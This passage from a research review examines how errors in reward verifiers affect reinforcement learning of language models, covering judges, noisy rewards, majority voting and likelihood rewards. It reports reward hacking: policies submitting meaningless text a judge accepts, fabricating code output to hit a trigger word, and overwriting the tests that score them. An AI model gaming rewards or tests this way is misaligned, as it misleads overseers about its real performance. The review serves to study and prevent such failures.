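An audit measures a verifier on one set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers also had lower recall on stronger models' answers, because those models solved harder problems whose answers the rules could not parse.

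The same researchers then showed that a judge can do better in an audit but work worse as a training reward. They fine-tuned a small judge to recheck answers that a rule had rejected, which raised its recall on those answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. They then used it to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. After about 450 iterations, the training reward jumped while the reward that GPT-4o would have given fell steeply, because the policy had started submitting meaningless text that the judge accepted.

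The best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rule alone and 57.3% for the rule with the original, less accurate judge. The fine-tuned judge did more harm in general science, where the policy's score on a graduate-level test fell slightly, from 36.4% before training to 35.9%. Training with the rule alone raised it to 41.4%.

The original judge could also be fooled. When Huang and colleagues gave it meaningless or manipulative answers directly, it accepted several kinds more than 20% of the time. They suggest the policy was too weak to discover these answers during training. Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. In a training run with one of them, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

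A judge with high recall can still be unsafe to train against. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests, then evaluated the resulting policies by running the tests. The best validation score, roughly the average share of tests passed, was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs they saw, but the smaller one accepted more wrong programs. The reward it gave kept rising while the policy's true score fell to 0.652. Each judge had only one run and saw only its own policy's programs, so the experiment does not isolate which property of the judge mattered.

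### Random flips

Policies can learn from rewards with many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for every rollout on a random share of the questions. These runs produced the peak MATH-500 scores quoted earlier, 72.0% with 40% of questions flipped and 75.9% with none. Training failed at 50%, where the reward carries no information.

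Lv and colleagues measured the untrained model at about 5%, but Huang and colleagues measured the same model at 64.6% with a different prompt and checker. Much of the rise from 5% may therefore reflect learning to present answers in the expected form. Measured from 64.6%, clean training added about 11 points and noisy training about 7, so the flips removed roughly a third of the gain. This comparison is rough because the evaluations differed.

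Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy only for using common reasoning phrases. Its score reached 70.2% before declining. As with random rewards, the policy scored high even though the reward did not check its answers.

The effect of random errors also depends on how they are grouped. Plesner and colleagues flipped test results at random on MBPP. When they flipped all the results for a question together, average scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Scores fell substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. The 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so larger losses are possible.

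Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so flips at these rates shrink the average update without reversing it, as the theory of random errors predicts. Flipping rollouts separately scrambles their order within the group and changes the standard deviation used to normalize the advantages. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 with separate flips of each rollout and 0.854 with separate flips of each test. These scores suggest that flipping individual rollouts affects final performance more than Lv and colleagues had assumed, although the runs with separate flips had only two random seeds each.

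### Errors tied to a feature of the output

Verifier errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two base models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact answer key. They planted one error at a time in the verifier and trained each policy for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

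| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
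| Accepts any output with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Having the verifier reject a common format did little harm because the policies learned to use other formats. Having it accept near misses stopped progress early because almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50. Rewards within a group were then equal and gave the policy nothing to learn from.

The two word triggers had different effects because they came with different ways of answering. The polite opening usually came before ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic, while the programming word led the policies to write code and then make up its output. Rewarding that habit caused it to replace the arithmetic.

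Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C_t = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n}{n}$$

*a*₁ to *a*_n are the advantages that the *n* rollouts containing trigger *t* would have under the accurate verifier. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the two right answers each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If one right and two wrong rollouts contain the trigger, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58)/3, or about +0.19. If three wrong rollouts and no right ones contain it, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

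To test the measure, they trained 51 policies, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show how it interacts with the phrase's initial frequency:

| Initial outputs containing the phrase | Conditional advantage | Accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers caused collapse, while a rarer one with nearly the same conditional advantage faded before it did harm. Phrases associated with right answers spread through the policy's outputs along with correct reasoning, until almost every output earned a reward and progress stalled.

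The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the trained policy. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted both. Yet the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that these policies learned from the one-sided error to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

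When training used an accurate verifier in one step out of ten, policies that would otherwise have plateaued mostly improved later instead, but preventing collapse required using it in half the steps. The policies usually kept producing the trigger. The faulty verifier then rewarded every rollout equally, so the policies learned only from the steps that used the accurate verifier.

### Errors the policy cannot trigger

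Some false positives depend on features that a policy cannot easily control. When Egashira and colleagues accepted any output whose length was within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and training was only slower. Wider ranges, and ranges near the policy's natural length, were easier to hit and kept accuracy lower.

A policy also cannot exploit a trigger it never produces. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never used the programming word during training, so it learned about as well as with a clean verifier. The base models also did not exploit the word when it earned a false reward only half the time, probably because correct answers were rewarded more reliably.

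Wrong answer keys do more harm than these cases, because training rewards the recorded mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong labels taken from a model's own answers, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The policy cannot spread such an error to other questions by learning a phrase or format.

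### Leaky tests in real use

Planted errors may be unusually easy to exploit, so Zhang studied errors already present in a real test suite. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and decision rules. One group of policies trained on 250 MBPP tasks with the original tests as the reward, and the other trained on the same tasks with the much larger set of extra tests. Each group had five random seeds and trained for 400 steps. Zhang ran the full experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, then repeated it with a DeepSeek and a Llama model of similar size.

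In the Qwen runs, the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points relative to the stricter ones. On held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with extra tests, the strictly trained policies were only 0.20 points better, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. In all three model families, the bound stayed below the preregistered limit of 1.5 points.

These bounds are less reassuring because the gains from training were small. The Qwen model improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by less on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that gain. The study also covers only small models and short runs.

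The 8.4 points overstate how much bad code the policy wrote. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in the Qwen runs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% were genuinely wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests and time limits. Genuinely wrong programs made up 45.4% of these failures for the DeepSeek model and 62.8% for the Llama model.

False rewards did not become more common during training in any of the families. The untrained models already wrote many of the same wrong programs, and the leaky tests kept rewarding them. When a right and a wrong program both pass, they get the same reward, so the reward does not lead GRPO to favour the wrong one. Unlike a planted keyword, a gap in one exercise's tests usually can't be exploited on the next. That would fit Wilson and colleagues' account, in which errors without a common direction tend to cancel across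 a batch.

A small audit before training predicted which tasks would produce false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this measure correlated strongly with their ranking by false rewards in training (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). The audit did not establish how much harm the false rewards would cause. In the Qwen runs, held-out tasks with leaky tests showed a gap of 1.6 points, but that analysis was exploratory and the other two model families did not clearly show the same result.

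### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed work published up to September 2026, conclude that verifier errors do the most harm when the policy can discover them and learn to repeat them, and that their frequency matters less. Random errors mostly delay learning but can also lower final accuracy. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Errors tied to particular questions tend to cause gradual or limited losses.

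Whether a policy discovers an exploit depends partly on chance and on the model. In one experiment, 5 of 10 runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. In another, policies could overwrite the tests that scored them, but only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Fixing known exploits helps but can leave others. Retraining judges on strings that had fooled them prevented the collapses, but a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

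The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Because the studies' training setups differ so much, Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects and not their size.

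The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models may have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

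## Experiments with hidden answers: rewarding agreement and confidence

Researchers can test rewards for agreement or confidence by withholding an answer key from training and using it to score the trained model. They can also use the key to track true accuracy during the run, and train a second copy of the model with the key to measure how much accuracy is lost without labels.

This design works only where labels exist. Almost all the experiments use mathematics problems with short final answers, which a program can compare and count. They give little evidence about tasks such as writing, where no two responses match. Labels can also influence training in ways that would be impossible in a domain without them. Researchers can use them to choose training settings or the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), and in CPMöbius, Li and colleagues used them to reward the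 coach.

### Early results

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test questions without the answers. For each question, they sampled 64 responses from the policy to take a majority vote, then trained on 32 of them with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on each test before and after training. AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

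| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small in science. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also raised its scores on the others, so it had done more than settle on answers to particular questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that the trained model scored 68.1% with single attempts, compared with 50.8% for the original model's majority vote over 1,024 responses.

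Other groups replaced the vote with a confidence reward in the same year. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with self-certainty, which rewards the policy for high confidence in each next-token prediction. When a frozen copy of the model scored the responses, the policy learned to exploit it by about step 100. When the current policy scored its own responses, training remained stable for all 150 steps, but longer runs by other researchers collapsed.

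### Wrong labels, right rewards

At the start of one TTRL run that Gupta and Joshi cite, 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because wrong answers often differ from one another, so even when the majority label is wrong, other wrong answers often don't match it and correctly receive no reward.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 and none of eight rollouts finds it. Two rollouts give 14, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 14, so two rollouts wrongly earn a reward. The other six correctly earn nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

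When the label is right, all the rewards are right. If 37% of the labels and 92% of all the rewards are right, the rewards on questions with wrong labels must be right (0.92 − 0.37)/0.63, or about 87%, of the time. A group of 64 responses can reach that figure if the wrong answers are varied enough.

The 92% figure overstates how informative the reward is. In the example, each rollout that gave 14 has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58, so training raises the probability only of 14, which is wrong.

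The figure also depends on the policy's mistakes staying spread across different answers. In the earlier example, where five rollouts gave 14, two gave 12 and one gave 9, the label was the same wrong number, but only one of the eight rewards was correct. A wrong label therefore does more harm as the policy becomes more consistent. This may help explain the weak results on GPQA, where each question has only a few options and wrong answers are more likely to match. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

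### Early gains and later collapse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* contains the most systematic of these experiments. Its main runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition tests, majority voting at first matched or beat training with the answer key, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

The researchers varied the randomness of sampling, the number of rollouts, the size of each update and the penalty for drift. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Even with the most stable choices combined, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

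Training collapsed sooner with more rollouts per question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 steps with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. A larger vote estimates the policy's most likely answer more reliably, but it also reinforces that answer more strongly when it is wrong.

A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, but its strength, β, was just 0.005. At that value, under the sharpening theorem, the odds of the majority answer can grow by a factor of *e*^200 in a single idealized round, so the experiment does not rule out that a much stronger penalty would help.

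Policies failed in different ways depending on the reward. With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually. The sequence-probability reward led to very short answers because it tends to be higher for short responses. Rewards based on average entropy or average log-probability led to repetitive text, because a policy can raise these rewards by adding words that are easy to predict.

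To see whether training corrected mistakes, the researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the average log-probability reward. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next token. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident in its original answer.

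In an experiment with six training problems and two test problems, training on a problem that the model got wrong could still correct its answer to a different problem. But the model had already corrected its answers to the same two test problems in the single-problem runs, so the effect may not extend to problems where the model is confident in a wrong answer.

A model can also raise its average accuracy by answering some problems more consistently while losing the ability to solve others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which majority-vote training left average accuracy flat or higher, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%.

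### Small training sets

In the same study, majority-vote training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers repeated the smaller settings with three random seeds, and the policy never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512.

In a more extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but the model's scores improved on two competition tests. The paper suggests that a policy can memorize a few answers without changing much else. With 32 problems, it drifted only about half as far from the original model as with 512. Wilson and colleagues had expected errors to build up when the same questions are repeated. Errors did build up on these 32 problems but did not spread to others.

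*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* therefore recommends intrinsic rewards for adapting a model to a small set of test questions, as Zuo and colleagues did. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained by majority vote on AIME 2024 and AMC questions, improved slightly and then fell below its starting performance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a small training set reduces the risk of collapse but does not remove it.

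Stability also depends on the starting model. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model first trained on worked solutions stayed stable. Larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same family, although Zuo and colleagues had found that larger models gained more. Both could be true if a larger model's votes are more accurate at the start but training also reinforces its mistakes faster.

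The paper proposes using the time to collapse to estimate how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. Its "Model Collapse Step" is the training step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards agree with the answer key. For seven models, this ranged from 14 to 195 steps, and models that lasted longer generally gained more when trained with correct labels. Measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training every model with the key. The paper describes the measure as label-free, but its definition compares each reward with the correct one, so someone without a key would need another sign of collapse.

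*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* notes that there is still no formal framework for predicting when such labels are reliable.

### When random rewards also work

Some of the gains in these experiments may have little to do with votes or confidence. In the random-reward experiment described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost three-quarters as much on MATH-500 as it did with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that these gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 test.

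A random reward has no connection to the response, so the increases and decreases it causes in a token's probability should cancel on average. The researchers who reported the result attributed the gains to GRPO's clipping limit. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 10% stops gaining once it reaches 12%. A token at 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so the limit stops its fall at 72% but never stops its rise. Random changes therefore no longer cancel, and the policy drifts toward what it already did most often. For this model, that included reasoning in computer code, which the researchers linked to its higher scores.

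Another group blamed contamination. If the model had been trained on the MATH-500 problems, almost any update might lead it to reproduce memorized answers. In the group's experiments, only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark that could not have been in the model's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the model's developers acknowledged possible contamination because the training and test problems in the MATH collection are so similar.

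*Exploration vs Exploitation* instead favours the strength of the starting model as the explanation. It calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and it found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. In its account, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its choices.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the input matters. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. Results after 500 steps differed sharply depending on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. The paper argues that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes reinforce. The effect also depends on the model, since two starting models changed by different amounts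 when trained on identical responses and rewards.

These explanations are compatible, and Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500. This is better evidence for majority voting than the Qwen models' larger gains, because random rewards did not help Llama models much. However, Zuo and colleagues mainly compared their trained models with the untrained ones, not with models trained on random rewards.

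### Checking the majority answer

A reward that depends on a check can stay useful longer than one based on agreement. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. Its rewards became less accurate around step 200, as training pushed it toward exploiting the check, but their accuracy then recovered. It solved more puzzles than a policy trained on confidence. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from above 60% to over 80%.

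Chen and colleagues used an outside check for harder mathematics. Rollouts that give the majority answer earn a reward only if a computer can prove that answer correct. One model translates the problem and the answer into the formal language Lean, a second checks that the translation preserves the meaning, and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. Checking only the majority answer limits the method to one proof search per question.

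A failed search does not show that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the proof attempt may have been at fault. If all rollouts then earned zero, the policy would learn nothing from the question. Chen and colleagues instead give most of the reward to the more popular minority answers. If the majority answer has a share α of the rollouts, rollout *i* receives

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{if it gave the majority answer} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

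Here *z*ᵢ is the share of the other minority rollouts that gave the same answer as rollout *i*, *z̄* is the average of these shares, and *c* is a small constant, 0.01 in the main experiments. The rewards always add up to zero.

In the earlier example, α is 5/8. Each rollout that answered 12 has one match among the other two minority rollouts, so its *z* is 0.5. The rollout that answered 9 has no match. If Lean cannot prove that the answer is 14, the rewards are as follows.

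| Final answer | Number of rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 2 | +0.108 | +1.20 | −1.29 |
| 14 | 5 | −0.002 | −0.03 | +0.77 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.204 | −2.26 | −1.29 |

The correct answer gains here because it is the runner-up. The rule would favour a wrong runner-up just as strongly, including when the majority was right and the proof search failed.

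Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
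| Agreement with a 72-billion-parameter model | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Majority vote checked in Lean | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The Lean check closed almost the whole gap between majority voting and the answer key, but on the two smaller models, using a much larger model's answers as labels worked about as well. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using any outside source more capable than the policy, since the three models in the Lean pipeline, with 32 billion parameters each, are also far larger than the policies.

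One of the paper's own comparisons makes the size of the Lean check's benefit uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards the majority answer even when the proof search fails. According to their formulas, this version gives exactly the same rewards as plain majority voting, because the majority answer earns 1 in either case. Yet it averaged 28.3 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32.6 and 41.4 for plain voting. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor results to the reinforcement of false consensus, but plain voting reinforces it equally. The gaps must come from chance or from an unreported difference between the runs, and on both Qwen models they are larger than the Lean check's lead over majority voting.

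The check also tripled the time per training step at first, from about 100 seconds to 300, but the extra time shrinks as training continues because the system stores results for answers it has already checked. Checking with a 72-billion-parameter judge added only 80 seconds. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the pipeline accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for the judge, but the pipeline missed more of the right answers. It also covers fewer of the harder problems. The translator produced a valid formal statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems.

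A less reliable check can help if it only adjusts the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to answers that an external tool supports, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that this weighting beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, although only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool accepted were right. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse.

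### Buying labels for selected questions

Where experts can answer some questions but not all, a trainer can pay for the labels that matter most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

*A*ᵢ is the advantage of rollout *i* with the correct label, and *Ã*ᵢ is its advantage with the majority label. If the majority is right, the gap is zero and the correct label would change nothing. In the example with five rollouts for 14 and two for the correct answer, the gap is 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.66 for eight rollouts. If all eight rollouts are wrong and their answers are scattered, as in the example where 14 appeared twice, the gap is 2.83. A correct label would then stop training from reinforcing 14, but there would be no correct rollout to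 reinforce instead.

Trainers cannot calculate the gap before they have the label, so Wang and colleagues predict it. A small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the policy's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the lengths of its responses. Questions with the most trustworthy votes keep the majority answer as their label, but they get less weight when the classifier is less sure. For the rest, a second classifier predicts the gap. The system requests labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps and drops the others from training.

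Wang and colleagues bought labels for 20% of the questions and tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes plus 20% correct labels, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes plus 20% correct labels, chosen by the true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
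| The full method, with 20% correct labels | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All correct labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The full method recovered 71%, 55% and 88% of the difference between majority voting and full supervision. Labels chosen at random recovered almost none of it, and those runs still collapsed. With labels for 40% of the questions, the smallest model matched full supervision.

The choice of labels explains only part of the improvement. The full method beat selection by the true gap, even though it had to estimate the gap, because it also discarded questions with untrustworthy votes. The simpler methods also improved when Wang and colleagues removed the majority-labelled questions and trained only on the purchased labels. If a trainer can buy a few labels, adding many questions with unchecked votes may be worse than leaving those questions out.

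## Experiments with free-text answers: rewarding the probability of a reference

Majority voting does not work for explanations or written proofs, but if a reference text exists, trainers can reward the policy for how probable that text becomes after its reasoning. The policy generates its reasoning without access to the reference. The trainer then replaces the policy's own answer with the reference and computes the probability the policy gives to each of the reference's tokens, which takes one pass through the network. Unlike a confidence reward, this reward scores text that the policy did not write.

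### Why a probability can replace a check

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version of this reward VeriFree. For a question *x*, reasoning *z* and reference *y*\*, the reward is π(*y*\* | *x*, *z*), the probability of the whole reference. If only one wording is correct, this equals the average reward from an exact-match check:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\bigr] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x,z)$$

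Every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference. Suppose the reference is "6" and the policy produces two lines of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Probability of "6" afterwards | Average exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 apples minus 2 leaves 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 apples minus 2 leaves 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An exact-match check gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy samples, while VeriFree uses the average of that reward over possible answers, which is the probability of the reference. Zhou and colleagues prove that using the average never increases the variance of the gradient. Each update also trains the policy to write the reference after its reasoning. This training is weighted by the same probability, so the second line has little influence.

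They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with references shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that compared answers. The table gives accuracy on two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Test | Before training | Separate verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
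| 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as training with a verifier, without a second model in memory. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the runs with a verifier also penalized bad formatting and answers whose length differed from the reference's.

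### Longer references

VeriFree multiplies token probabilities, so its reward is close to zero for long references. At 0.9 per token, a hundred-token text has a probability of about 0.00003. One unlikely word can also dominate the product. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the token probabilities instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and the first rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold but the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55.

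Some references are easy to guess without any reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore take the average probability the policy assigns to the reference after reasoning, subtract the average it assigns when answering immediately, and replace negative results with zero. If reasoning raises the average from 0.50 to 0.65, the reward is 0.15. They also drop questions whose rollouts all earn similar rewards.

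They trained three models on non-mathematical questions, 77,000 in all, and averaged the scores over seven tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Reward | Gemma2-2B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.9 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based matching | 25.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Separate trained verifier | not tested | not tested | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | not tested | not tested | 49.4 |
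| RLPR | 26.0 | 42.3 | 53.6 |

RLPR's lead over simple matching is clear only on Llama. Averaging the probabilities was essential to the method. When Yu and colleagues multiplied them instead, the Qwen model's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4. Removing only the subtraction lowered the score to 52.7.

The average has its own weakness, because it gives a decisive word no more weight than any other. In a twenty-token reference, cutting the probability of "increases" from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the average by only 0.04. Even so, the reward agreed well with human markers in a small test on 50 general and 50 mathematical questions. Yu and colleagues report that on the general questions it separated right from wrong responses at least 20% better than the trained verifier did. The responses came from a model that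 had not trained on this reward, so the test does not show whether a policy could learn to exploit it.

### Treating the reasoning as a hidden variable

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from a different goal, which is to make the reference as probable as possible over all the reasoning the policy might produce. The data contain questions and references but not the reasoning between them, so they treat the reasoning *c* as a hidden variable. The quantity they want is the logarithm of an average over *c*, and samples do not give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Their method, JEPO, instead maximizes a lower bound that follows from Jensen's inequality:

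$$\log \mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[\pi(a^* \mid x,c)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[\log \pi(a^* \mid x,c)\bigr]$$

Here *a*\* is the reference. If the two lines of reasoning about apples are equally likely, the reference has an average probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. The average of the two logarithms is −1.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30. Averaging the probabilities of several rollouts before taking the logarithm brings the bound closer to the true value. Tang and colleagues got better results this way with four rollouts than with the simpler bound.

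Logarithms also keep long references usable. If the probability of every token in a 100-token reference falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the probability of the whole reference falls by about 0.00002, but its logarithm falls by 1.1.

Like VeriFree, JEPO trains the policy to write the reference after its own reasoning, but it gives this training the same weight however bad the reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues object that this teaches a policy to write "6" after reasoning that ends in 7. Tang and colleagues' tuning of JEPO partly supports this objection. A weight close to zero worked best for short mathematical answers, and Tang and colleagues suspect that higher weights led the policy to memorize the references. For proofs, a weight of about 1 worked better.

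They tested JEPO on three kinds of data, using Llama 3.1 models:

- On MATH, whose short answers a program can check, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on test problems as with ordinary RLVR. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 70%, slightly more than with RLVR.
- On about 22,000 mixed problems, the checker could not handle at least 40% of the answers. RLVR improved slightly faster by the checker's own marks. When a judge rechecked the answers that the checker had rejected, JEPO came out slightly ahead, especially on the problems the checker could not handle. A combined method, which used JEPO only when no rollout had earned a reward, did well on both measures.
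- On about 58,000 written proofs, JEPO made held-out proofs more probable than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data. (Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the references directly.) Nobody marked proofs written by the trained models, so the result does not establish that they were more often valid.

### When the reasoning disappears

A later comparison by Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, casts doubt on whether these rewards teach reasoning for long answers. They trained two three-billion-parameter models with each type of reward. On mathematics with short answers, every type worked about as well as right-or-wrong rewards. The results on written proofs were very different, as the figures for the Qwen model show. Lower perplexity is better, because it means the model gives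 the reference a higher probability.

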